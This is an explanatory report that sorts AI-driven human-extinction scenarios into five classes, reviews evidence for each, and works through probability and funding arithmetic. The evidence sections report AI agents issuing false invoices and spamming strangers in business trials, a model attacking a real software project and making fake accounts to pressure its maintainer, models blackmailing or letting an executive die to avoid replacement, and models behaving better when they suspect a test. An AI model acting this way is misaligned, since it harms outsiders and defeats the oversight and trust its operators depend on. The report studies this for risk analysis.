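Davidson and colleagues worry about AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, and about systems with a secret loyalty that somebody built in and later inspections miss. They also worry that a few people could have sole access to the most powerful systems for tasks such as planning strategy or breaking into computers. Their proposed safeguards include inspecting models for hidden loyalties and giving several independent bodies access to the same capabilities.

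This is an argument rather than experimental evidence, but it makes an early step in the robotics story more plausible. In that story, some employees resign in protest, but a company run by AI systems might have nobody who could resign. The argument does not fit into a single intent class, because a president who used such systems to kill would belong under states and a chief executive who did so would belong under institutions. People who seize power usually want a country to rule, so the argument does not by itself explain why a coup would lead to omnicide.

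Attempts to let AI run small businesses suggest that companies are still far from managing without people. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test by Andon Labs, which studies how AI agents behave in business. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. They had bank accounts, web hosting and the ability to create further agents, but no human help. After 77 hours, all 15 businesses had lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra had the smallest average loss, $89, but sold nothing.

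In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each received $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None earned anything, but few human founders would make a profit in three days either, so the agents' behavior is more informative than their losses. One sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 for work it had not done, another collected about 780 job seekers' addresses and bombarded them with emails, and almost all chose to be inactive most of the time. They were willing to cheat, but a company at war with a government would also need persistence.

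A longer trial showed a similar weakness. Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000 to open and run a shop in San Francisco. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reported that Luna wrote an attendance policy, lost track of it, and took months to act against an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna recommended dismissal only after the lab prompted it to look for its own policies, and human staff reviewed and carried out the decision. The shop was not yet profitable.

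Other evidence points the other way. *No employees and prototypes within days* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that two entrepreneurs in Helsinki let an AI agent manage the construction of an automated biotechnology laboratory, including a budget of about $500,000 and instructions to contractors. An investor told the paper about another start-up that had a drug in animal testing but no employees. People at an outside firm presumably looked after the animals.

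Progress on simpler tasks has been quick. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small office shop for about a month in 2025 and came close to success, with some curious failures. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson told Lichtenberg (2026) that within six months the office vending machine ran so well that it had become "a bit boring". He has a commercial interest in the claim, though his company also published the 15 losses.

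These cases all depend on people outside the business to deliver goods, repair equipment and generate electricity. The company in the robotics story can do its own mining, manufacturing and defense. No trial involves a business nearly that self-sufficient, and none tests whether executives who had such a company would release a plague.

### People who want everyone dead

For the terrorist plot to work, some people must want to kill everyone, and the same people must be able to do it. Torres (2018), in *Who Would Destroy the World?*, studied the wish. The question was who would destroy humanity if they had the means, and Torres found several kinds of people who might:

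- religious extremists who believe that a catastrophe will bring about a better world;
- radical environmentalists who regard humanity as a disease of the planet;
- people who conclude on moral grounds that it would be best to end all suffering by ending life;
- individuals with a private hatred of humanity, including some school shooters.

Eric Harris, one of the two killers at Columbine High School in 1999, wrote in his journal that he wanted to kill all of mankind. The Gaia Liberation Front openly argued for human extinction to save the Earth.

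These motives closely resemble those of Critch and Tsimerman's plotters, although the wish to give AI a "fresh start" is newer and less documented. Torres's cases show that omnicidal wishes exist, but not how common they are, and many people who write about having such wishes would never act on them.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect, came unusually close to having both the wish to kill everyone and the resources to attempt it. It had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological weapons failed, and its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995 killed more than a dozen people. The sect had thousands of members, so Critch and Tsimerman's scheme would probably put an omnicide by such a group under institutions, and the evidence about motives therefore applies to both classes.

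*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial relevant to whether AI could have supplied the skills that Aum lacked. In a real laboratory, 153 novices attempted biology tasks with either language models and the internet or the internet alone. Four people (5.2%) in the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet-only group, so the trial found no significant benefit from AI.

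The result doesn't rule out a benefit, because so few people finished that even a fairly large effect could have gone unnoticed. The group with AI did slightly better on four of the five tasks, and a later analysis of all five estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

Novices gained far more on tasks they could do at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) found that access to language models made novices about four times as accurate as people who had only the internet. On three of the four problem sets with expert scores, the assisted novices beat experts working without AI. The most likely reason for the different results is that a model can supply knowledge but not hands-on skill. People with some laboratory training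 might therefore gain more than beginners, but the laboratory trial did not include them.

The models in the laboratory trial dated from mid-2025 and are now well behind the best available. Neither trial tested rehearsals in a simulated world, the most unusual part of the terrorist story. A simulation might reveal flaws in a plan without making anyone better at laboratory work. A group that produced a dangerous disease would still have to reach people in isolated places.

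### AI systems that attack outsiders

The best evidence that an AI system might harm people without being asked to comes from a test that went wrong. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was giving AI agents a cybersecurity challenge. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour, and the agents had internet access. On 28 July, the institute's monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff found that an agent had submitted malicious code to a real software project, and they stopped the tests.

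Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* quotes figures from the institute, which ran the challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

One innocent explanation is that the model did not realise its targets were real. That is plausible for four other incidents that Anthropic investigated, in which Claude reached the open internet through a configuration error after being told it was in a simulation. The UK institute tested the explanation for Mythos 5 by replaying the scenario, and published the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack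 less often. When the researchers asked it separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful.

The investigation also described how Mythos 5 had made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. According to the institute, no harm resulted. Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore be a response to the test, and the models might behave worse outside it.

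This test is relevant to the part of the AI takeover scenario in which a system bribes and intimidates an employee to get what it needs. Mythos 5 also treated an outsider as a means to an end, and knowing that this was harmful did not reliably stop it. But it was working on a task people had given it, and it endangered a software project rather than anyone's life. The test also differed from ordinary use because it lacked safeguards and had a live connection.

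*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) tested the choice between a goal and a human life more directly, in a controlled experiment. Models from several developers were each given control of a fictional company's email. Each model learned that an executive intended to replace it and that his plans conflicted with the goal it had been given. The executive then became trapped in a server room without enough oxygen. An automatic alert would bring help unless the model canceled it, which its instructions allowed only for false alarms. Most of the models were willing to cancel the alert and let him die.

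Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that the situation was extremely contrived, giving the model an unusually simple way to remove an obstacle and few peaceful alternatives. The models may also have guessed that nobody was really in danger. In a related blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and about 7% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. If those statements reflect what the model was treating as true, artificial tests could make models look safer than they are.

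The life at stake in the laboratory dilemma was fictional, and the July incident threatened no lives, although its targets were real. Neither comes close to meeting RAND's four requirements for extinction. A model's willingness to let one person die to protect its goal also does not show that it would aim to kill billions.

### Work and decisions passing to machines

In the farming story, people hand over work and then decisions to AI, as theories of gradual disempowerment describe, until they can no longer protect their food supply. No one has to attack humanity for this to happen. The most detailed measurements of such a handover come from companies that develop AI. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) collected them for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*.

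AI systems already do most of the routine work. Claude writes more than 90% of the code Anthropic adds to its software, and OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 working days of AI effort for every day of human work. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI leads, rather than merely assists, rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

People check very little of what the agents do. Anthropic's automatic monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff read about 50 of those. The monitors flag only one or two transcripts in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million, so people read at most about one in a million. Much of this activity is presumably harmless, but staff depend on other AI systems to identify the harmful part.

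Decision-making has shifted the least from people to AI. People still set the broad direction of research and make the most consequential choices, such as whether to release a model. Pistillo and colleagues expect this to change because people increasingly slow the work down. Anthropic reports that Claude spends about 80% of its working sessions waiting for a human. In a 100-minute session, doubling the model's speed would save only 10 minutes, whereas removing the waits would save 80. The faster the models become, the more a company gains by taking people out of the process, and a company that keeps them in may fall behind its rivals.

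This is good evidence for the competitive pressure that starts the farming story, with some qualifications. Companies publish these figures voluntarily and measure them in different ways, so nobody can combine them into an industry-wide trend. AI research is also unusually easy to hand over to AI systems, because it happens mostly on computers and the people who do it build the tools. The shop in San Francisco shows how much slower the handover can be when a business needs people on site for tasks such as opening the door.

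Pistillo and colleagues, however, mainly fear that misaligned agents could sabotage safety tests and pass their goals on to the next generation of models. If such a system later killed everyone on purpose, the omnicide would belong in the AI class, so the same figures support two classes.

For the unintentional class, the largest gap between the evidence and the scenarios is whether delegation can be reversed. A company that delegates decisions to AI could still insist on human approval tomorrow, at a cost, but the population in these scenarios cannot take back control of its decisions. None of these figures concern farmland, votes or the legal rights of robots, and they don't show why every country would let its people starve.

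### The strongest evidence and the missing links

Nearly all of this evidence is about how a catastrophe might begin, rather than how the harm would spread across the world or reach people in remote places.

Some classes are also easier to study than others. A developer can put a model through thousands of hypothetical dilemmas at little cost, but nobody can test a worldwide famine, and a government that automated its red lines might well keep them secret. Thin evidence for a class may therefore reflect how hard it is to test, and does not show that the risk is low.

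| Class | Strongest evidence | Missing link |
|---|---|---|
| States | Models in Payne's simulated crises often used nuclear weapons and never made a concession | Governments that let machines start a war, and a war that leaves almost no survivors |
| Institutions | An agent can manage the building of a laboratory, but all 15 businesses in Andon Labs' test lost money | A company that can supply, repair and defend itself without outsiders, and whose leaders would release a plague |
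| Individuals | Torres documented people who wanted everyone dead, while Hong and colleagues found no significant benefit from AI in the laboratory | A group with both the wish and the practical skill, and a weapon that reaches isolated people |
| AI systems | Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project, and in replays it attacked as often when told that the target was real | A system that can take power and keep it, and that has a reason to kill almost everyone |
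| Unintentional | The share of Anthropic's research that AI leads rose from under 1% to 26% in six months | A similar handover of farming and government that people cannot reverse, almost everywhere at once |

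## Estimating how likely each class is

Critch and Tsimerman do not assign probabilities to their classes, so anyone who wants to know which class is most dangerous has to estimate the probabilities themselves. The arithmetic is short, but people often get it wrong, usually because the classes overlap or the estimates refer to different outcomes.

### Adding up the classes

Suppose a forecaster estimates the chance of each kind of AI omnicide before 2100. These figures are invented and serve only to show the arithmetic:

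| Class | Invented probability |
|---|---|
| Unintentional | 2% |
| States | 1% |
| Institutions | 0.5% |
| Individuals | 1% |
| AI | 3% |

If the classes are mutually exclusive, the chance of any AI omnicide is the sum of their probabilities, 7.5%. The first-match rule makes them exclusive only if the forecaster applied it when estimating. Suppose half a percentage point of the AI figure comes from futures in which terrorists and their AI system both intend to kill, and the forecaster has already counted those futures under individuals. The AI figure should then be 2.5% and the total 7%.

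Without the rule, the classes can overlap. Almost everyone can die only once, so an overlap here means that two routes to omnicide were both under way and either would have been enough. If the five risks are also independent, learning about one tells the forecaster nothing about the others. Humanity then has to escape all five, and the forecaster multiplies the chances of escape:

1 − (0.98 × 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.99 × 0.97) ≈ 0.073

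The total is about 7.3%. It is slightly below the sum because adding counts some futures twice.

Adding the probabilities of separate risks gives nearly the same total as treating the risks as independent when the probabilities are small, but not when they are larger. For *Prioritizing risks from AI* (2026), 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk and judged that 18 of them each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Adding eighteen risks of 10% gives 180%, which is impossible. Treating them as independent gives 85%, which is possible but no better justified, because risks such as cyberattacks and competition between developers contribute to one another. The experts counted anything that killed over a million people or cost over $100 billion as a catastrophe, so even a correct total would be of little use for estimating the chance of omnicide.

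### A race as a shared cause

A race between developers could raise several of these risks at once. Companies might skip safety tests, making a misaligned system more likely, and release capable models sooner, which would help terrorists. Governments might automate their weapons before understanding how the machines would behave.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that an all-out race has a 10% chance of happening and that omnicide is possible only if it does. For the five overall probabilities to stay the same, each risk has to be ten times as high during a race: 20%, 10%, 5%, 10% and 30%. If the risks are independent of one another during a race, the chance that at least one of them leads to omnicide is then about 57%. Multiplying this by the 10% chance of a race gives 5.7%, compared with 7.3% before. The total is lower because more of the bad outcomes fall in the same futures. It could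 be as low as 3% if every other route led to omnicide only in futures where the AI route did too.

The forecaster who assumed independence was therefore wrong about the total by less than two percentage points. But on learning that a race had begun, they should have raised their estimate from 7.3% to about 57%, and they would have had no reason to raise it under a model with five independent risks.

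### Counting the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, classify the ways in which humanity could survive. They begin with an argument for doom that has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Each premise can fail in two ways, which gives four stories:

- *Technical plateau:* the science proves too hard, so AI never becomes powerful enough. The money and talent going into AI count against this story. So does the possibility that millions of merely human-level systems, in charge of the economy and weapons, would be dangerous enough.
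- *Cultural plateau:* humanity bans the research. The ban would have to last for thousands of years, although every country and company could gain by breaking it.
- *Alignment:* powerful AI systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity. Competition for resources, and human attempts to control the systems, could bring those goals into conflict with ours.
- *Oversight:* people reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity. The more powerful the systems become, the more reliable this has to be.

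Cappelen and colleagues compare the situation to tossing up to four biased coins. If the first lands heads, humanity survives. If it lands tails, humanity tosses the second, and so on, and four tails mean doom. The chance of doom is therefore the product of the four chances of failure, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier stories have already failed. They work through several imaginary forecasters:

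| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

For the alignment fan, for example, the calculation is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216. The pessimist thinks each story is one ninth as likely as the strong optimist does, but their estimates of doom differ by a factor of 6,561. A forecaster who puts each story somewhere between 5% and 25% gets a chance of doom between about 32% and 81%. (Cappelen and colleagues give 24% as the lower figure, but 0.75 multiplied by itself four times is 0.32.)

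They conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%. Someone who is 80% confident that one of the two plateaus will save humanity still leaves a 20% chance that humanity will face extremely powerful AI. To keep the total risk below 5%, this person must also be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight would work in that case.

The main objection is that the total depends on how many stories one counts, even when nothing about the world differs. A forecaster with no idea how likely the four stories are might give each a 50% chance, as the moderate optimist does. If the forecaster instead merged the two plateaus into one story and alignment and oversight into another, and gave each a 50% chance, the risk of doom would be 25%. Adding a fifth story to the original four, such as several powerful AI systems keeping one another in check, would make it about 3%. Cappelen and colleagues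 acknowledge that there may be other survival stories and leave readers to add them, but see no reason why this would vindicate the strong optimist. That seems fair, though 5% is not a firm minimum.

The stories can also fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines this problem for seven alignment techniques and seven conditions under which they might fail. If every technique failed under the same conditions, using several would give no more protection than using one. Likewise, if each of the four stories has a 50% chance of failing, the chance of doom is 6.25% when the failures are independent but 50% when the stories always fail together. A race between developers could plausibly cause a joint failure by preventing a ban, rushing the work on alignment and leaving too little time for oversight. A shared cause can therefore raise the chance that all four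 stories fail eightfold, although it only slightly lowered the total across the five classes.

Conditional estimates are meant to deal with this. The forecaster should ask how likely oversight is to work in a world where scientists succeeded, politicians did not agree on a ban and alignment failed. An estimate of how likely oversight is to work in general would usually be too hopeful.

"Doom" is also broader here than omnicide. It includes extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. The time frame is a few thousand years. The total can't be divided among Critch and Tsimerman's classes, because Cappelen and colleagues deliberately leave aside how AI would destroy humanity. Oversight as they define it would not help in the farming story, because people would have no system to detect that had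 the goal of destroying humanity.

### Outcomes with and without a catastrophe

Sienicki and Sienicki divide the total in a different way, by whether a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI happens first. If *C* is the catastrophe, *E* is reaching at least one of their three endpoints (extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment), and *Q* is the chance of avoiding all three once the catastrophe has happened, then:

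P(*E*) = P(*C*) × (1 − *Q*) + P(*E* without *C*)

They supply no numbers. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe, a 70% chance that humanity would avoid every endpoint afterwards, and a 4% chance of reaching an endpoint without a catastrophe. The chance of reaching an endpoint after a catastrophe is 0.10 × 0.30, or 3%, so the total is 7%. A forecaster who considered only catastrophes would miss the other 4%, which is more than half the risk.

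These two parts can be added, even if the same race between developers contributes to both, because the catastrophe either happens or does not.

The formula also shows why *Q* alone is a poor measure of safety. Suppose better monitoring mainly prevents catastrophes that people would have recovered from. The chance of a catastrophe falls from 10% to 4.5%, while the chance of one that leads to an endpoint falls only from 3% to 2.5%. *Q* then drops from 70% to 44%, although the world has become safer.

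The second part of the formula consists mainly of gradual disempowerment. It contains no omnicides, because any omnicide would be a civilisation-scale catastrophe. The first part is not the probability of omnicide, because the survivors of an omnicide might recover, and a war that killed only half of humanity might still cause an irreversible collapse.

### The questions behind the published estimates

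None of the following surveys asked about omnicide. The newest figures on catastrophes are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), from a survey of AI experts and other forecasters between 19 May and 10 June. The institute also ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022, and *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* gives the tournament's results for two outcomes. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller project with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. Fifty-nine people at a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk gave estimates in February 2026.

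| Who answered | Outcome | Median estimate by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Human extinction or permanent human disempowerment | 25% |
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI-related catastrophe in which over 10% of people die within five years | 10% if AI progress is rapid, 2% if it is slow |
| Tournament, 2022 | AI kills at least 10% of people within five years | AI experts 12%, superforecasters 2% |
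| Tournament, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | AI experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% |
| *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* | AI causes an existential catastrophe | Concerned group 20%, sceptical group 0.12% |

(Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events such as elections and wars.)

The summit's 25% is high partly because of the wording. The question covered disempowerment as well as extinction, and it did not mention AI, so a nuclear war or a natural pandemic would count too. One respondent put extinction alone below 10% but thought there was a significant chance of disempowerment. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. The answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with half between 14% and 50%. People who attend such a summit usually already think these dangers deserve their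 attention, so the survey is better evidence of the views of worried specialists than of those of AI researchers in general.

The institute's 2026 figures concern a much milder outcome. A disaster that killed 10% of people would leave about 7.5 billion alive. The experts also gave separate estimates for two imagined worlds. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median estimates for a catastrophe by 2050 were 1% in the slow world and 5% in the rapid one. Combining such estimates into a single figure would require weighting them by how likely each kind of progress is.

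The tournament offers the best comparison because the same people estimated both outcomes. For both groups, the median for extinction was about a quarter or a fifth of the median for a catastrophe. The probability of omnicide should lie between the two, since killing almost everyone is harder than killing 10% of people and easier than killing everyone. If that ratio also applied to the experts who answered in 2026, their 10% estimate would imply a 2% to 2.5% chance of extinction in the rapid world. This is only a rough conversion, because they were different people answering four years later.

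Sometimes an outcome that sounds worse gets a lower estimate only because it is narrowly defined. Participants in the adversarial collaboration also estimated the chance that more than 60% of humans would die within five years. The concerned group's median was 32%. The sceptical group's was 1%, about eight times that group's median for existential catastrophe.

Different deadlines cause similar confusion. Hubinger's figure of over 10% for extinction applied to a single decade. A 25% risk by 2100, if spread evenly, would be only about 4% per decade, so he is much more worried than the typical summit attendee, although his number is lower. However, many people expect most of the risk to come soon.

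Journalists sometimes confuse the chance of an AI takeover with the chance of human extinction. In Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that AI systems "will take over" at 10% to 20%. Axios gave the same range as his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction. The two chances would be equal only if a takeover always led to extinction.

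### From a takeover to mass death

Greenblatt's estimate for Redwood Research is a 25% chance of extinction if misaligned AI takes over, counting only deaths that the takeover causes within 300 years. Multiplying Hinton's figure by this estimate would give a 2.5% to 5% chance of extinction, though this combines two people's guesses.

Greenblatt also estimates that around 50% of people would die in expectation. He gets there by adding the 25% chance that everyone dies to the deaths in the other 75% of cases, in which he expects about 35% of people to die on average:

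0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35) ≈ 0.51

An average death toll of 50% of humanity could mean that half of humanity is certain to die, in which case there is no chance of omnicide, or that there is a 50% chance that everyone dies and a 50% chance that nobody does. Estimating how likely each class is therefore requires the probability of each death toll, not just the average.

### Estimates for separate scenarios

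Few surveys have divided the risk by type of scenario. In August 2020, 75 of the 135 AI safety and governance researchers who received one such survey answered it. They assumed that an existential catastrophe due to AI had already happened, and divided 100% among possible explanations. The match to Critch and Tsimerman's later classes is approximate:

| Scenario in the 2020 survey | Closest class |
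|---|---|
| One hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world | AI |
| Many AI systems learn to seek influence and later fail catastrophically | AI |
| AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people want | Unintentional, if it kills people |
| A war between humans that AI made worse | States |
| Deliberate misuse outside such a war | Institutions or individuals |

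The median for each of these five was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. These medians add up to at most 82.5%, although each person's answers should have added up to 100%. This can happen without any error because the median respondent can be a different person for each scenario, but it means the medians can't be used as shares of the total without adjustment.

Respondents also disagreed strongly, which the similar medians do not show. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, while 89% of respondents gave at least two scenarios no more than 10% each. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The high figure for "other scenarios" suggests that the list had important gaps, and most of the scenarios that respondents described in their comments had no public write-up at the time.

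Multiplying one of these shares by the overall risk gives a probability. If the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI were 10% and war accounted for 12% of it, the risk from war would be 1.2%. Some of that risk would be of collapse or disempowerment, so the probability of an omnicide by states would be lower. The survey predates ChatGPT and most of today's AI agents, so it is too old to show what researchers believe now.

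### Whether such numbers should guide policy

Hinton called his own figure a "wild guess", and Axios quoted him as saying that people who give such estimates are reporting a "gut feeling". In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a government that restricts people's freedom because of a risk must be able to justify its estimate of that risk, and that no available method can justify one for extinction from AI.

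Estimates of the risk of extinction by AI rest on personal judgement. Insurers can predict car accidents from the records of many similar drivers, but no past event resembles extinction by AI closely enough to be used this way. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids, which are rare, because they have records of thousands of small impacts and know enough physics to extrapolate from them. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and its regulation will develop. Judgements differed widely in the 2022 tournament, where a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction at 12% or more and a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

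Narayanan and Kapoor explain why a forecaster's track record is a poor guide to how well they estimate the probability of rare events. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of everything, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would rate a one-in-a-million danger ten thousand times too high, yet under a common scoring rule it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other was better. The same rule imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives a probability of zero to an event that then happens, so forecasters who are unsure have a reason to choose a higher number.

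In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replied that people who refuse to use numbers still have to use words such as "negligible", which different readers understand very differently. Numbers also show how people respond to evidence. Suppose one person puts the risk at one in a million and another at 10%, and then an AI-enabled cyberattack shuts down the American power grid for a day. If the first person's estimate rises to one in a thousand and the second's only to 10.2%, the changes show that the second person had expected something like this and the first had not.

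The reply also cites Metaculus users, who put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and at 70% by 11 February, less than two weeks before it happened, while newspapers were still publishing contradictory predictions. This example makes forecasting look good, but it does not answer Narayanan and Kapoor, who accept that forecasting works for geopolitical events. Wars have happened many times, and the question about Ukraine was settled within months.

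Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest against exact figures. Nobody could defend an estimate of 3% for the AI class against one of 1% or 10%, and a ranking of the five classes based on such estimates would be no more reliable. But it does not follow that the risk is small. A reader who commented on their essay pointed out that uncertainty also applies to their own claim, stated with some confidence, that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible, and the reader asked whether policies should also work if the risk were high.

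Some decisions need a more precise estimate than others. A researcher quoted in the newsletter of the AI critic Gary Marcus recommends starting with the level of risk at which a decision would change. If a government would pay for a safeguard whenever the risk was above 0.1%, it does not need to know whether the risk is 2% or 20%. If the safeguard were so expensive that it made sense only above 5%, the difference would matter a great deal, and nobody currently has the evidence to settle which figure is right.

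## Using the classes to set priorities

Rough probabilities can still help a funder or government choose between safeguards if it knows which classes each one would affect. It can then estimate how much each safeguard would lower the total risk for its cost, and check which classes nobody is covering.

### Matching safeguards to classes

Critch and Tsimerman hold that each class warrants different preventive measures. The match is looser than this suggests, because some safeguards counter a weapon no matter who uses it. Early detection of new diseases, fast vaccine production and stocks of protective equipment would help against a terrorist's plague, a robotics company's pathogen or a virus that escaped from a laboratory. Other safeguards serve only one class:

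| Safeguard | Classes it could help with | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic defences | All five | Famines, drone wars and other deaths without a disease |
| Human control of weapons | States and AI | Terrorists, famines |
| Protection for farming and other industries that serve people | Unintentional | Deliberate attacks |
| Monitoring of companies that sell simulated worlds | Individuals | Groups that run simulators on their own computers |
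| Alignment research | AI | People who want to kill and have AI systems that obey them |

A rule that a human must approve every attack would slow the war over red lines. It could also hinder an AI system that had broken into military networks, if approval required a physical step that software could not imitate. It would do little in the robotics story, because the executives who want to fight would be the ones giving approval.

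The table pairs alignment research with only one class because even a perfectly obedient drone fleet would attack when a rival crossed a red line. A well-aligned model would refuse to help a terrorist while it is controlled by a developer who wants it to refuse, but a group with its own copy could retrain it.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend including measures that reduce whole classes of risk. Restricting access to dangerous information, for example, could hinder many malicious groups, whatever they planned to attack. Some measures are broader still and target *risk factors*, which are conditions that weaken humanity's defences but cannot themselves cause extinction. A regional war is a risk factor because it makes countries less willing to cooperate on anything else. Broad measures work even against scenarios that nobody has thought of, but their effects are harder to estimate,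 so a funder who insists on measurable results will tend to neglect them.

### Comparing what each safeguard would achieve

Survival requires preventing all five kinds of omnicide, so no class is safe to ignore, but the classes do not necessarily deserve equal funding. In the invented estimates that add up to 7.5%, the AI class is the largest, at 3 percentage points. Eliminating it would still leave a risk of 4.5%, more than half of the original total. Cutting the AI class by just a sixth would reduce the total by half a percentage point, as much as eliminating the institutions class entirely.

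A safeguard that weakly affects several classes can also do more than one that strongly affects a single class. Suppose that a programme of alignment research would halve the AI class. Suppose also that institutions and individuals would mostly attack with diseases, so that a programme of pandemic defences would halve the risk from both, but would cut the risk from states and AI by only a fifth and the unintentional risk by a tenth. These figures are invented too:

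| Class | Now | With alignment research | With pandemic defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unintentional | 2% | 2% | 1.8% |
| States | 1% | 1% | 0.8% |
| Institutions | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| Individuals | 1% | 1% | 0.5% |
| AI | 3% | 1.5% | 2.4% |
| **Total** | **7.5%** | **6%** | **5.75%** |

The pandemic programme is slightly better if both cost the same. If it cost twice as much, alignment research would be the better purchase, at 1.5 percentage points per unit of money compared with about 0.9 for the pandemic programme. The comparison should use the effect of the next unit of money rather than the average effect of past spending, because a large class may already have so many researchers that one more would add little, while the first few people to work on a small class might achieve a lot.

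The first-match rule can also hide part of a safeguard's value. Better alignment might prevent some of the omnicides classed under individuals, because a terrorist group may depend on its AI system's willingness to take part. Someone comparing safeguards should therefore check which scenarios each one would prevent, instead of relying on the class totals.

### Halving one stage of a catastrophe

A funder also has to decide when to intervene. A threat has to get past prevention, response and resilience, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write the chance that it gets past all three as

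*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

Here *c* is the chance that the threat causes a catastrophe, *g* is the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and *e* is the chance that the global catastrophe causes extinction. For omnicide, *e* must instead be the chance that the global catastrophe kills almost everyone. Because *p* is the product of *c*, *g* and *e*, halving any one of them halves *p*.

Suppose the 3% for the AI class comes from *c* = 20%, *g* = 50% and *e* = 30%. Halving any one of these reduces the class to 1.5%. Subtracting ten percentage points from each does not have the same effect:

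| Change | Calculation | Risk from the AI class |
|---|---|---|
| *c* falls from 20% to 10% | 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.3 | 1.5% |
| *g* falls from 50% to 40% | 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.3 | 2.4% |
| *e* falls from 30% to 20% | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 | 2% |

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise funders to ask which of the three probabilities their money can halve the most times. If the same sum could halve *c* once or *e* twice, resilience would be the better investment, because halving *e* twice would reduce the total to a quarter instead of a half.

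It may be very hard to halve a probability close to 100%. A large asteroid that hit the Earth would almost certainly cause a global catastrophe, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would spend money on deflecting it or on securing food supplies rather than on a futile response. Permanent control by a hostile AI system is similar. Once a system could hunt people indefinitely, people could do little to lower *e*, and most of the effort would have to come earlier.

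The result also holds only if the other two probabilities stay the same. Suppose better policing halves *c* by catching the clumsy plotters. The skilled ones who remain are more likely to spread their disease worldwide, so *g* rises from 50% to 80%. The risk then falls from 3% to 2.4% instead of to 1.5%. Defences can also interfere with one another. Restricting traffic during a pandemic might slow its spread but delay research on a treatment.

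Additional spending on the same layer usually achieves less, because the cheapest improvements come first. A large budget should therefore cover all three layers, but a small one might be best spent entirely on the most effective layer. The formula does not show how to divide money between threats. For that, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest adding up one such product for each threat, but this would also require knowing how spending changes every probability, which nobody knows for the five classes.

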